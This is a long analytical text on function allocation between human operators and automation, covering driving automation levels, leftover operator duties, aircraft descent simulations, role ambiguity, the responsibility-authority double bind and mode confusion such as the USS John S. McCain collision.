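|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns or intervenes briefly | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Do the other, watch the car's part and correct it at any moment |
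| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road and the system, decide when to use it, and step in without waiting for a request |
| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | Stay ready to take over when the car asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving in certain conditions, and reaches a safe stop by itself if necessary | Nothing in those conditions, but perhaps drive outside them |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a person could | Choose the destination |

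The person's duties do not shrink steadily as the level of automation rises. Going from level 1 to level 2 relieves the driver of her remaining steering or pedal work, but she still has to watch as closely as before. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes mixed findings on how drivers respond. In some studies, drivers looked away from the road much more often with the system on.

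At level 3 the driver may look away, but she must be "receptive" to the car's request to take over and respond appropriately. The system switches off "an appropriate time" after the request. Unlike a sleeping driver, one reading a novel probably counts as receptive, but how many seconds she needs to take over depends as much on the traffic as on her.

Even careful readers can disagree about what a level requires of the driver. Under J3016, a level 2 driver must supervise the system and intervene as necessary to keep the vehicle safe. Bouzekri and colleagues interpret this as leaving the driver responsible for everything except steering and speed while the system is on. But a driver who must correct bad steering seems to be responsible for the steering too. The level alone does not determine who is responsible, though laws on automated vehicles may.

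The levels also leave out some systems that give drivers new duties, such as automatic emergency braking, lane-keeping assistance and ordinary cruise control. A company testing a self-driving car may need someone to watch it constantly, whatever level its engineers are aiming for. Uber needed someone to do this in the test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

Driving levels and the ten-level scale have the same weakness. They define the machine's share of the work and leave the reader to deduce the person's duties. A level is a reasonable label for a proposal if the designer also writes out the person's duties at that level.

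### Changing the division during work

In the approaches described so far, the designer fixes the type and level of automation in advance. *What to Automate* (2013) attributes many of automation's unexpected problems, including losses of performance and safety, to this practice. In *adaptive automation*, the division of tasks changes during the work.

An event, such as a sudden drop in chlorine, can trigger a change in how much the machine does. So can a decline in the operator's performance, as with the assembly robot that does more when its human partner falls behind, or the operator's condition. *Human-automation interaction research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013) reviews ways to classify an operator's "functional state", which researchers often estimate from signals such as heart rate and brain activity.

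The operator can change how much the machine does herself, but someone too busy to adjust the dose may also be too busy to ask for help. If the change is automatic, it can happen sooner, but it may be based on a wrong estimate of her workload, since a fast heartbeat could mean that she is overloaded or that she has just climbed the stairs.

Adaptive automation is meant to keep the operator's workload manageable and to give her enough manual work to stay involved, but these aims can conflict. If a waterworks automates dosing in busy periods and returns it to the operator in quiet ones, her workload will be more even, but she will practise only when the work is easy. To prepare for difficult periods, she would need to dose by hand during some busy ones, when automation would help her most.

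Hancock considers repeated switching between manual and automatic control a problematic long-term strategy because of the "hand-over" burden each time a person takes or gives up control. Jamieson and Skraaning warn that if the right level of automation depends on the circumstances and the operator's state, researchers may end up describing one situation after another instead of giving designers general predictions.

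Adaptive automation also requires the operator to know whether she or the computer is currently performing a function. Her duties change with each arrangement, so she can't learn them just once, as she could with a fixed division. If she thinks the computer is dosing when it has just returned the job to her, nobody is dosing. If she thinks the job is hers when the computer is still doing it, both may correct the same low reading and put too much chlorine in the water.

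Caldwell and colleagues describe the boundaries in such systems as "fluid (and sometimes conflicting)". They want astronauts who will work with robots on Mars to know what the automation is doing and to be able to take over its functions.

The person and the machine can also act on the same control together, so that neither has to hand it over. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) debate the two approaches for cars in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*. Sharing avoids the abrupt change of a handover, but a driver who feels the wheel move may not know how much of the steering she is doing.

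Where control does pass to the operator, the designer can require her to confirm that she has it, as a pilot does aloud when taking over from another pilot. The waterworks computer would keep dosing until she pressed a button to accept control. The designer would also have to decide what the computer should do if it can no longer dose safely and she has not pressed the button.

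## Listing the duties left to the human

When a waterworks installs a new computer, its operator may have to press a button to accept control. This duty may appear in neither her old job description nor the computer's specification, so somebody has to write a separate list of what she must do.

### How leftover duties arise

Bainbridge traced the problem to designers who see operators as unreliable and inefficient, and so try to remove them from the system. The operator can end up with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that have nothing in common except that they were hard to automate, and the designer may have given little thought to how to help her do them.

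Bainbridge, writing mainly about process industries such as chemical production, divided the operator's remaining tasks into two categories. The first is monitoring the automatic system, which requires knowing what correct behaviour looks like. This is harder in a batch process because the right values change as the batch proceeds. The second is responding when the system goes wrong, either by taking over or by calling someone more experienced. An operator who takes over has to steady the process by hand and diagnose the fault to decide whether to shut down or try to recover.

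If one of the operator's duties is to call someone more experienced, that person has to be reachable and keep their skills in practice. An alarm also creates a duty, because someone has to notice when it stops working. A designer who writes "the operator calls the supervisor" or "an alarm sounds" has not finished the list until it includes these further duties and who has them.

Monitoring and taking over are a good start to the list, but it also needs to include setting the machine's targets, which even a driver using cruise control has to do, and work that nobody tried to automate. Bainbridge noted that a plant may run and shut down automatically while its operators still start it up by hand. She also quoted a 1975 paper by Bibby and colleagues, who found that even highly automated electricity networks needed people for "supervision, adjustment, maintenance, expansion and improvement",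 most of which happens outside the control room.

### A procedure for writing the list

It helps to sort duties by origin. Some remain because the designer did not automate them, some exist only because of the automation, and some arise only when something fails. A designer can find all three kinds by working through the functions in order:

1. List every function, whoever performs it, including those needed for start-up, shutdown and maintenance.
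2. Write down who performs each one. If a person and a machine share a function, split it until each part has one performer.
3. For each function that the person keeps, write down the action and the information it requires. She may have picked up some of that information while doing work that the machine now does.
4. For each function that the machine takes, write down what the person must do to make it work. She may have to switch it on, give it a target, tell it about changes, answer its messages or check its results.
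5. Suppose that the machine stops, does the wrong thing or reaches its limits. Write down who notices, how they notice, what they do and how long they have.
6. Collect all of one person's duties and go through an ordinary day and a bad one, looking for duties that arise at the same time.

Here is part of the list for an imaginary waterworks with an automatic chlorine pump.

| Origin | Duty | When it arises | What the operator needs |
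|---|---|---|---|
| Not automated | Investigate complaints about taste | A resident calls | Recent readings for that street |
| Created by automation | Set the target chlorine level | The river water changes | The permitted range and the recent trend |
| Created by automation | Compare the sensor with a sample taken by hand | Every morning | A test kit and a stated tolerance |
| Created by automation | Accept control from the computer | The computer nears its limits | The reason, and enough time to respond |
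| Arises on failure | Notice that the pump has stopped | At any time | An alarm that works without the pump's computer |
| Arises on failure | Dose by hand | Before chlorine falls too low | The current level, the last good dose and a valve she can reach |

Listing the human's duties is harder than it looks because experienced workers do many things that no document mentions. *Avoiding Black Box Problems by Assigning an Active Role to Humans* (Dettling, Hamouche and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to list the duties of railway traffic controllers who deal with disruptions. Researchers interview or observe the controllers to learn what they do and why. They then arrange the findings as a *hierarchical task analysis*, which breaks an overall goal into smaller goals and the tasks that serve them.

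Dettling and colleagues use the hierarchy to choose work for AI agents. They start with the smallest tasks and look for ones with a clear purpose, understandable steps and a definite beginning and end. "Select the best rerouting strategy" is a poor candidate because it combines several actions and trade-offs. A better one is identifying which trains a disruption at a certain place and time will affect. The controllers remain responsible for the strategy and priorities, and decide when to use each agent. This gives them a more active job than approving an AI's plan, but coordinating many small agents is a new duty. One of the paper's criteria is whether the combination of agents would overload people. Dettling and colleagues had not yet built or tested such a system.

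In the second step, designers may allocate a function to something other than a person or a machine. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* describes a rule that the NRC proposed in October 2024, which would require applicants to submit an analysis of a reactor's safety functions and their allocation. Designers could allocate a safety function to a physical property of the reactor. In many existing reactors, for example, the nuclear reaction slows as the temperature rises, which gives operators time to deal with the cause. A complete list of the operators' duties would include what they have to do in that time.

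### Five requirements for the whole allocation

A complete list can still describe a job that nobody could do. In *Requirements for effective function allocation*, Feigh and Pritchett set out five requirements that apply to people and machines alike:

1. *Each party can perform each of its functions.* A designer checks this one function at a time.
2. *Each party can perform all of its functions together.* A controller's change of route may require a flight crew to reprogram the automation, reply to the controller and find new charts within a short time. Each task may be manageable on its own.
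3. *The teamwork is reasonable.* The coordinating duties also have to pass the first two checks.
4. *The allocation suits the way the work changes from moment to moment.* If the pilot controls the plane's pitch while an automatic throttle controls engine power, a change in power can alter the pitch, and the pilot has to compensate.
5. *The designers chose the allocation deliberately.* They should do so early, before they build the technology and its displays.

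A written list is most useful for checking the second requirement. Feigh and Pritchett also want the person's functions to form a coherent role. Ideally, these functions draw on the same information and serve goals she can recognise, so that she can adapt her work when conditions change. This is difficult when she is given leftover tasks from many parts of the system.

The fifth requirement concerns the design process, but it also affects the list of duties. Once a company has built the technology, changing the allocation may cost too much. Feigh and Pritchett observe that companies may then deal with the problem through procedures and training, which usually give the operator more to remember.

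The requirements do not determine which allocation a designer should choose, and Feigh and Pritchett did not intend them to. They also leave much to the designer's judgement, such as how much teamwork is "reasonable". Some of the extra monitoring comes from mismatches between authority and responsibility, which Feigh and Pritchett call the "responsibility-authority double-bind".

### KOMPASS and the quality of the remaining job

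A person may be able to do everything on the list and still have a poor job. KOMPASS, a method that researchers in Switzerland developed for designing automated work, addresses this problem. In *The Theoretical Rationale of the STSD Tool*, Grote, Waefler and colleagues (2002) object that allocating tasks by cost, by what is left over after automation, or by comparing humans with machines does not deliberately create meaningful jobs.

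KOMPASS has criteria at three levels. For the interaction between person and machine, designers ask whether the person can understand, predict and influence the automatic process. For the person's own work, they look at features such as variety, planning, contact with other people and opportunities to learn. For the work system, they ask whether people can deal with disturbances where they start, and whether team members can do each other's jobs.

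*Task completeness* is the criterion most relevant to leftover duties. Grote and colleagues take it from a psychological theory that emphasizes tasks that are complete in both sequence and hierarchy. Roughly, this means a person prepares, carries out and checks the work, and the job includes some planning as well as routine action. By this standard, the waterworks operator's task of deciding whether to warn residents was incomplete under leftover allocation, because the machine had done all the work leading up to the decision.

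The method also involves the people whose work will change. A design team organises the project, has experts analyse the existing work, discusses its own assumptions about design, then derives requirements for the new system. Workers who take part can point out duties the designers missed. Grote and colleagues warn that a design team's assumptions about what is good for workers can easily disrupt the discussion and create resistance.

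Černetič and Blatnik (2005), in *Human-Centred Collaborative System Supporting JIT Delivery in Manufacturing*, applied a version with 19 criteria at Iskraemeco, a Slovenian maker of electricity meters. The company's software handled about 90 delivery requests a day for some 360 components from 35 outside partners and eight internal suppliers. Evaluators multiplied each criterion's importance (0 to 2) by a rating (1 to 5). They rated the individual jobs very good on average and saw the most room for improvement in the flexibility of the allocation between people and machines.

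The final evaluation relied on an extended interview with the staff who developed and maintained the software, so it is unclear how far workers on the production line would have agreed. Because the scoring multiplies by importance, an evaluator can also remove a problem from the score by giving its criterion an importance of zero. KOMPASS is probably more useful as a set of questions to ask the people doing the work than as a way to produce a score.

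### What automating airspeed adds

Before the paper on requirements appeared, Pritchett had led a Georgia Institute of Technology project that wrote out a pilot's duties in detail. It ran from 2006 to 2010, and Eric Johnson was its principal investigator by the end. Johnson's final report to NASA, *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, begins with a single function, controlling airspeed.

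If the pilot controls the speed herself, the model has one action, reading and adjusting the airspeed, which she repeats every two seconds. If the autopilot controls the speed, it repeats this action every 0.02 seconds, and the pilot now has to update its target speed. The update takes her two seconds, and she makes it after a minute or when an air traffic controller gives an instruction.

Automating airspeed control relieves the pilot of frequently adjusting the speed, but she must now set a target speed. Flying does not inherently require this setting, so without the autopilot nobody could enter it wrongly or forget to change it. If she is still responsible for the airspeed, she must also monitor whether the autopilot controls it properly.

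### Four allocations for a descent into Los Angeles

Johnson's team then modelled a Boeing 747-400 descending from 31,000 feet to land at Los Angeles. The flight computer can follow a programmed route, or the pilot can dial in targets for heading, height and speed. The autopilot works the controls either way, so the pilot isn't flying by hand even in the "mostly manual" allocation. The last column gives the number of entries for the pilot in the report's duty tables.

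| Allocation | Who receives the controller's instructions | Who steers the route | Who manages height and speed | Pilot duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly automated | Computer | Computer | Computer | 26 |
| Mostly automated | Pilot, who programs them in | Computer | Computer | 29 |
| Mixed | Pilot | Computer | Pilot | 34 |
| Mostly manual | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot | 34 |

The highly automated version did not exist when the team modelled it, so they assumed that controllers would send instructions straight to the flight computer by data link. The pilot's list in that version is still only eight entries shorter than in the mostly manual one. Seventeen duties appear under all four allocations.

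Sorting the highly automated list by origin shows what the pilot's job would be:

- *Not automated:* she extends the flaps and landing gear, works the speed brakes, gives the approach briefing and completes two checklists.
- *Created by automation:* she changes entries in the flight computer, confirms its target height and speed, confirms messages sent by data link, and checks which point on the route it is heading for.
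- *When the flight departs from the plan:* she slows down if permission to descend comes late, and responds when the computer warns that the plane needs more drag.

The list omits taking over from a failed computer and dealing with a broken data link. The team simulated late instructions, changes of route and tailwinds, but no breakdown of the automation. Anyone using the list for a real cockpit would have to add the duties that arise when the automation or data link fails.

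The descriptions can also be too brief to act on. One entry is only to modify pages in the flight computer. In the late-descent scenario, the computer would not let the aircraft descend faster than a preset limit. The pilot could override the limit, but the team assumed that she would not notice it. A useful entry would therefore include checking the limit whenever permission to descend came late, and show where to find it.

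### How the simulation worked

The team simulated an ordinary descent and three kinds of disruption: late permission to descend, an unexpected change of route, and an unexpected tailwind. Each disruption came in three versions, making ten scenarios in all.

The simulated pilot worked in one of three *control modes*, patterns of behaviour that determined how much she monitored. In the opportunistic mode, she dealt with immediate needs and checked only height and speed. In the tactical mode, she made most of the checks, at regular intervals. In the strategic mode, she made all of them and tried to anticipate problems. The team also limited her to 3, 7 or 50 simultaneous actions, where 50 was effectively no limit. They simulated 360 flights, one for each combination of four allocations, ten scenarios, three control modes and three action limits.

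The team assessed each allocation with eight measures:

- *Workload*, which it estimated from the number and duration of the pilot's actions.
- *Coherence*, or how cleanly the allocation divides the work.
- *Mismatches* between authority and responsibility.
- *Interruptions* by the automation during checklists and briefings.
- *Boundary conditions*, or how long the automation spends outside the conditions it can handle.
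- *Adaptation*, or whether the allocation suits the way the pilot is working.
- *Stability*, measured by how many actions she could not predict.
- *Mission performance*, including thrust, landing time and broken height or speed restrictions.

To calculate coherence, the team drew a hierarchy of 21 functions. It has two goals at the top, such as flying and landing safely, followed by three priorities, six general functions and ten detailed ones. The *coherence percentage* is the share of these functions that belong wholly to the pilot or wholly to the automation.

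In the highly automated allocation, all ten detailed functions have a single owner, but only four of the six general ones do, because managing the plane's energy and managing communication are split. In total, 14 of 21 functions, or 67%, have a single owner. In the mostly automated allocation, the pilot both receives the controller's instructions and changes radio frequencies, so she handles all communication. This raises the total to 15 of 21, or 71%.

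### What the simulation found

The workload figures in the table come from flights with no effective limit on the pilot's actions. The interruption figures are averages across all flights.

| Measure | Highly automated | Mostly automated | Mixed | Mostly manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot actions per flight | 543 | 544 | 902 | 773 |
| Coherence percentage | 67% | 71% | 67% | 76% |
| Mismatched functions | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
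| Interruptions per flight | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 1.03 |

The mixed allocation gave the pilot the most to do because it combined duties from the other versions. She had to dial in height and speed targets, as in the mostly manual version, and also monitor the computer's steering, as in the automated ones.

As the team had expected, monitoring made up most of the pilot's actions in the two more automated versions, while the mostly manual version required more direct work and more interaction with the controls. The team had also predicted that more automation would not reduce the total workload. Johnson concludes that this prediction held, because neither the number of actions nor their combined duration differed significantly between the most and least automated versions.

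That conclusion is too strong. The highly automated version required about 30% fewer actions than the mostly manual one. The difference may have missed statistical significance partly because the results varied so widely, and the team created much of that variation by simulating pilots who differed greatly in how much they monitored. The figures support the more modest claim that automation changed the kind of work more clearly than it reduced the amount.

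When the team limited the simulated pilot to three actions at once, monitoring fell in every allocation, especially the highly automated ones. In the opportunistic mode, the pilot dropped all the monitoring that came from mismatches. These results mostly follow from the model's design, which generally gave monitoring a lower priority than other work and defined the opportunistic pilot as someone who does little of it. The simulation doesn't show whether real pilots behave this way, but it shows how much of the highly automated job goes undone if they do.

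The team expected the most automated and most manual allocations to have the clearest division of work. The mostly manual one did score highest for coherence, but the highly automated one tied for last. In that allocation, the computer received the controller's instructions while the pilot still changed radio frequencies, so automating one more task had split the communication work and made the pilot's role less coherent.

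As predicted, mismatches fell from three to none as the pilot took on more of the work. In the highly automated version, the pilot was responsible for the vertical path, the route and communication, while the computer handled all three. The team treated the autopilot as responsible for basic control of heading, airspeed and vertical speed, assuming that regulators had certified it for this. Feigh and Pritchett later wrote that automation cannot take responsibility for outcomes. If the pilot were also responsible for those three functions, the counts would be six, five, four and three, which keeps the same order but leaves mismatches even in the mostly manual version.

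The team also wrongly expected that reprogramming the computer in the change-of-route scenario would cause a surge of work in every version except the mostly manual one. The reprogramming added little work, and the pilot had less to do elsewhere because the new route had fewer points to pass through.

No allocation performed best in every scenario. When permission to descend came late, the plane spent over 40% longer well off its planned vertical path in the two more automated versions than in the other two. In the tailwind, the more automated versions did better because the computer adjusted the flight continuously, while the pilot corrected it less often. A designer would have to consider which situation is more common and which is more dangerous, and list the pilot's duties in both.

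### How much weight the numbers can bear

The pilot in these flights was a program that never forgot a task after an interruption and stayed in the same control mode from start to finish. It also flew alone, whereas airliners usually have two pilots, who have to coordinate with each other as well as with the computer. The researchers had to write the program's possible responses in advance, so they found it difficult to model a truly unexpected event.

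The team considered a measure valid if it detected problems that earlier research had described. This is a weak test because the researchers had built some of those problems into the model. For example, they attached monitoring duties to each mismatch, so an allocation with more mismatches was likely to require more monitoring. Johnson recommends comparing the results with those from real pilots in simulators or from actual operations. *Measuring human-automation function allocation*, a companion to the paper on requirements, also presents the eight measures as suitable for such observations.

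Coherence percentages also depend on how the modeller draws the hierarchy. If the single function for operating procedures were split into three, one for the briefing and one for each of the two checklists, all three would belong to the pilot. The highly automated version would then score 16 out of 23, or 70%, with no change to her job. Johnson accepts that the absolute values reflect such choices and recommends using the measure only to compare allocations. Even in those comparisons, a single function accounts for the gap between 67% and 71%.

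A high percentage doesn't guarantee a good job either. The highly automated and mixed versions both score 67%, although the pilot mostly monitors a computer in the first and manages the plane's height and speed in the second. An allocation that gave the pilot no duties could score 100%. The designer still has to read the list and ask, as in KOMPASS, whether the duties add up to a job that a person can do well.

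## Finding where the remaining duties are unclear or conflict

A list of the operator's duties can be complete and still leave her unsure what to do. If the list says "monitor the chlorine pump", one operator might glance at the screen every hour, while another tests the water by hand. Anyone checking the list has to ask whether the operator could tell what each entry requires, and whether she could do it without failing at another duty.

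### Role ambiguity and role conflict

Psychologists were studying such problems long before most workplaces had computers. In *Organizational Stress* (1964), Robert Kahn and colleagues treated a job as a role, which other people help to define by what they expect of the person in it. *Role ambiguity* is not knowing what the job requires. According to Bauer and Simmon, in *Role Ambiguity*, Kahn and colleagues held that a person needs to know three things to perform a role adequately:

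1. What other people expect of her, including her rights, duties and responsibilities.
2. Which activities will meet those expectations.
3. What her performance will mean for herself, for others and for the organisation.

The instruction "monitor the chlorine pump" gives the operator a rough idea of what others expect, but doesn't specify how to do it or what happens if she does it badly.

A worker faces *role conflict* when nobody could meet all of the job's requirements at once. QIC-WD's *Role Stress* (2022), a research summary for US child welfare agencies, gives several examples. Two people may make incompatible requests, a policy may forbid what a manager wants, or the job may require more than the worker's training and resources allow. Better instructions can resolve ambiguity, but a conflict remains until somebody drops a requirement, ranks the requirements or provides more resources.

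*A Meta-analysis and Conceptual Critique of Research on Role Ambiguity* (Jackson and Schuler, 1985) combined results from 96 articles. After correcting for measurement error and similar problems, Jackson and Schuler found that role ambiguity had a correlation of 0.47 with tension and anxiety and −0.46 with job satisfaction, where 0 would mean no link and 1 or −1 a perfect one. The figures for role conflict were almost the same. The link between ambiguity and performance was much weaker, at −0.12 when other people rated the worker. Most of the studies measured everything at one time, so they cannot show that unclear duties caused the tension.

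Jackson and Schuler found that people who got more feedback from others tended to have less role ambiguity, and this correlation (−0.58) was the strongest among the working conditions they examined. An operator whose automation rarely fails may get very little feedback on whether she is monitoring it well.

Most of this research used a questionnaire with statements such as "I know what my responsibilities are". Such a questionnaire can identify workers who feel unsure, but not those who are confident and wrong, such as an operator who believes that someone else tests the alarm when it is her job. A designer therefore needs to examine the duties as well as ask the people who have them.

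### Six kinds of unclear duty

The six kinds in the table bring together problems that researchers have mostly described separately. They are not an established classification, and one duty can have several of these problems.

| Kind | What the operator cannot tell | Example at the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| No signs to watch for | What a problem looks like | "Monitor the pump" |
| No threshold | When to step in | "Take over if necessary" |
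| Responsibility without authority or means | How to affect a result she answers for | She answers for the water quality, but only a manager can change the dose |
| Conflicting goals | Which goal comes first | "Keep the water safe" and "avoid interrupting the supply" |
| Doubt about who has control | Whether she or the computer is dosing | The screen shows the dose but not who is setting it |
| A split duty | Which person has to act | She and a contractor both receive the alarm |

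Conflicting goals are a form of role conflict. So is responsibility without means, because the job requires a result that the operator cannot produce. The other four kinds are mainly forms of role ambiguity.

### Watching without signs, stepping in without a threshold

In 1987 Sheridan described a supervisor as someone who observes displays, looks for signals of abnormal behaviour, makes small adjustments and decides when automatic control would "cease to be satisfactory". Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), found this vague and asked what "satisfactory" meant. In their view, such descriptions assume that the supervisor already knows which deviations to look for, that the evidence is unambiguous and that the right response is obvious. They doubted that any of these assumptions would hold in a difficult situation.

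They also distinguished two meanings of "monitor", watching for anomalies and watching for exceptions. An *anomaly* is process behaviour that departs from what the supervisor expects. An *exception* is a judgement that whoever or whatever is handling the situation is failing to manage it, or soon will be. At the waterworks, falling chlorine is an anomaly, and it becomes an exception only if the computer is failing to correct it. An operator who watches only the chlorine reading may interrupt a computer that is already correcting the problem. To spot an exception, she also has to see what the computer's actions are meant to achieve.

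The lack of a threshold for intervening caused trouble at Hoogovens, a Dutch steelworks, in the 1970s. Dekker and Woods cite a 1976 report on the automation of a rolling mill there, where supervisors could see little of what the new control system was doing. They were often unsure whether, when, or how to intervene. They also didn't know how their actions would interact with the system's automatic corrections, so they frequently left problems to get worse. These supervisors needed a way to predict the effects of their actions as well as a threshold for intervening.

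### Woods's double bind

In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods described what can happen when a person is responsible for a decision that a machine has largely made. He imagined a computer consultant, such as a program that diagnoses patients. The user enters the data, the computer offers a solution, and the user accepts or rejects it. The user is responsible for the outcome and, at least in principle, has the authority to overrule the computer.

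He doubted that users would have this power in practice. Since the user can only accept or reject the computer's suggestions, she may get into the habit of rejecting them all, perhaps by finding reasons to call the computer unreliable. Or she may stop deciding and accept whatever it suggests, because the consequences for her of wrongly overruling it would be too serious. Woods calls this danger the *responsibility-authority double bind*. Calling in a human specialist usually avoids it, because the specialist takes on both the decision and the responsibility.

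Even a user who is willing to overrule the machine may not be able to do so sensibly. Woods quotes a 1984 account of software for designing integrated circuits that excluded the engineer from the work. When it finished with "five wires undone", the engineer had to fix them without knowing why the program had placed anything where it did, and so had to rethink the problem from the start. Woods also quotes a proposal to let doctors enter facts they considered important even if the program didn't use them. Doctors would have appeared to have influence, but the unused facts wouldn't have affected the diagnosis.

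Woods's consultant was hypothetical, but Woods cited reports of the same double bind with simpler decision aids and at Hoogovens. He acknowledged that researchers knew very little about how well people filter another decision-maker's solutions. He preferred that the machine supply evidence to help the person decide. Under that approach, the waterworks software would show the operator which readings suggest contamination and which don't, instead of asking her to approve a diagnosis.

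Aviation still has this problem. Aerospace America (2026) reports a conference talk by Amy Pritchett, one of the researchers behind the five requirements for function allocation. Under US rules, she said, the pilot in command is legally responsible for the outcome of a flight however much automation is in use, even when flying the aircraft remotely. The pilot can delegate authority to the automation and take it back, but can't delegate responsibility. Pritchett complained that most automation can't detect when it has reached its limits and signal that it needs help, so the pilot has to discover the trouble, often with incomplete information. A pilot who fails to do so may be blamed for a system she barely controlled, a position researchers call a moral crumple zone.

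### How mismatches add work

Ijtsma and colleagues simulated arrivals at Schiphol, with three flight crews and one controller, and showed how responsibility for someone else's task adds monitoring work. They divided the job into eight blocks, such as speed control and dealing with unusual situations. The controller had authority over all eight blocks in one version, the crews had it in another, and authority was split between them in the other three. Responsibility was assigned in the same five patterns, which gave 25 combinations. Only the five combinations in which responsibility matched authority added no monitoring.

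In one combination, the only mismatch was that the crews controlled their speed while the controller was responsible for it. The controller still had three periods of heavy monitoring, starting about 100, 180 and 480 seconds into the simulation. The crews and controller needed to exchange the most information for the tasks themselves when authority was split fairly evenly, because each side then depended on what the other was doing.

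The finding that total workload depended more on responsibility than on authority follows partly from the design, since the program assigned monitoring to anyone responsible for another party's task. It is still a useful warning to managers who expect automation to free up an operator's time, because an operator who remains responsible for a function may have to monitor it instead of performing it. Johnson's simulated descents into Los Angeles also support this warning, because mismatches increased as the computer took over more of the flight.

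Because the simulated crews and controller were perfect, Ijtsma and colleagues could attribute any overload to the division of work rather than to a slow or careless controller. However, the monitoring actions were only placeholders and did not specify what the controller would look at. A designer can therefore use the simulation to identify that a duty to monitor exists, but someone still has to write down what it involves.

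### Conflicting goals and management by exception

In the 1990s, aviation planners proposed letting pilots choose their own routes and take more responsibility for keeping clear of other aircraft. Controllers would step in only when something exceptional happened. This is *management by exception*, an old business idea. In 1911 Frederick Taylor recommended that a manager should receive only short summaries in which an assistant had marked the unusually good and bad results.

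The proposal gave controllers goals that could conflict. They had to keep aircraft safely apart, but the new system was also supposed to handle more aircraft, and every restriction they imposed would slow traffic. One of the planners' conditions for controllers to step in was anything that compromised safety, which Dekker and Woods considered too vague.

To find out what the job would be like, Dekker and Woods brought together four working controllers, an airline pilot and a flight dispatcher, who helps plan and follow flights from the ground. They gave them pages from an invented future rulebook and showed them a series of still radar pictures. In the incident the paper describes in most detail, two streams of traffic were crossing when one aircraft lost its radio and stopped reporting its altitude, just after it had reported starting to climb. Nobody knew how high it was, or whether it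 would go on to its home base or land somewhere closer.

The group worked through increasingly mild responses:

- *Take control of all the incoming aircraft and keep them five miles apart.* One controller predicted "a mad scramble", and another thought that five miles might be twice what they needed.
- *Have every pilot announce each manoeuvre in advance.* A controller who was busy with the emergency would be flooded with messages.
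- *Take control of only the first few aircraft.* Nobody would know what those behind them were going to do, and a controller might even steer aircraft into each other.
- *Warn the incoming pilots about the silent aircraft.* The warning would mean little, because the group did not know where it was going.

The group did not agree on any of these. One controller finally asked, "do we have to do anything?" Another pointed out that the incoming pilots might see the silent aircraft better on their own displays.

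Dekker and Woods concluded that the controller faces a dilemma about when to step in. If she does so early, she has weak grounds and does not yet know which aircraft the problem will affect. She therefore has to restrict many of them, which slows traffic, annoys pilots and may give her more aircraft than she can handle. If she waits for better evidence, she may have too little time to use it. By then she can give detailed instructions to only a few aircraft, while the others nearby keep flying as they like.

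An automatic alarm does not remove the dilemma, because somebody has to decide when it sounds. An early alarm will flag conflicts that an experienced controller would know to ignore, while a late one makes her take over when the situation is already getting worse. Dekker and Woods would rather have the machine report continuously on how hard it is working to keep things on target, so that the controller can ask questions before she has to take over.

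Experience might not help the controller much either. If she steps in early, she may never learn whether there would have been a problem, so she may gradually wait longer until a close call frightens her into stepping in early again.

This was a small study with still pictures and no time limit, so it gives little evidence of how often real controllers would get stuck. But the group's failure to agree on a response is more striking because it had plenty of time to think. Dekker and Woods report the same trade-offs in their other incidents, which included thunderstorms and a loss of cabin pressure. They also argue that training cannot remove the dilemma. That is plausible, but the participants were new to the rules and the study did not test the effect of practice.

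An organisation can decide in advance how much delay it will accept for the sake of safety. A controller who knows that her managers will support an early intervention, even if it turns out to be unnecessary, can act on weaker evidence.

### Doubt about who has control

Many machines respond differently to the same input depending on their current setting, or *mode*. *Mode confusion* occurs when the operator loses track of which mode the machine is in. Sarter and Woods (1993) studied mode confusion among airline pilots using flight computers, and titled one of their papers "How in the world did I ever get into that mode?" Pilots have more to keep track of when a system has more modes, and a highly automated system can make this harder by changing modes without a command from the pilot.

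*Mode Error in Supervisory Control* explains that a mode error requires both a user who has lost track of the setting and a system that interprets the same action differently in different settings. An instruction to "stay aware of the mode" addresses only the user's part. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a NASA paper, traces mode problems to mistaking the current mode, not understanding how it behaves, and being unable to predict what comes next. A display that names the mode helps mainly with the first of these.

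The August 2017 collision of the US Navy destroyer *John S. McCain* shows how doubt about who has control can also arise between people. According to the Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, the captain ordered that the helmsman keep the steering while a second sailor, the lee helmsman, took over the throttles at another console. During the change, the crew accidentally transferred the steering to the second console too.

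A destroyer's helmsman believed that the ship had lost its steering. According to the US accident investigator's report, the NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*, the ship could be steered throughout, but not from his station. The system was in a backup mode that removed a safeguard against accidental transfers of steering control. The ship turned into the path of a tanker, and ten sailors died. The Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Steering Casualties* attributes the turn to confusion between two sailors about "who had control of what".

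### Duties split among several people

The captain's order was reasonable, since it gave each sailor less to do. But it also created a new duty, to make sure both of them knew who was steering. Whenever a designer or manager splits a duty, someone has to be responsible for coordinating the parts.

Information can get split up in the same way. In Dekker and Woods's radio-failure exercise, one controller suggested calling the silent aircraft's airline, whose dispatchers might be able to tell from engine data whether the plane was climbing. Another participant objected that this would take a lot of coordination. Dekker and Woods warn that people in such a system might together know everything needed to solve a problem and still fail to combine it in time.

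One remedy is *responsibility charting*, in which managers list the most important areas of work, each person says what they think their role is in each, and the group discusses the differences until it agrees. Bauer and Simmon describe a two-year experiment by Schaubroeck and colleagues (1993) in which this process reduced role ambiguity and employees' dissatisfaction with their supervisors. At the waterworks, the group might find that the operator and the contractor each assume the other will answer the alarm. The chart would need updating, though. Schaubroeck and colleagues observed that people tend to stop negotiating their roles once they have settled into a job, and that ambiguity then comes back.

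### Why duties stay unclear

A common explanation for unclear duties is that designers specify the machine and neglect the operator. Bouzekri and colleagues reviewed methods for designing automation and found that most help designers choose which functions to automate. Several researchers had stressed the importance of authority and responsibility, but none explained precisely how to divide them. Bouzekri and colleagues therefore developed a notation that marks both for each task. They demonstrated it on a simple game, so we don't yet know whether it would make a pilot's duties clearer.

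This explanation fits the cruise control manuals, which give exact speeds for the car but only general advice for the driver. It is incomplete, though, because psychologists have also found role ambiguity among salespeople and managers, whose jobs automation designers did not define.

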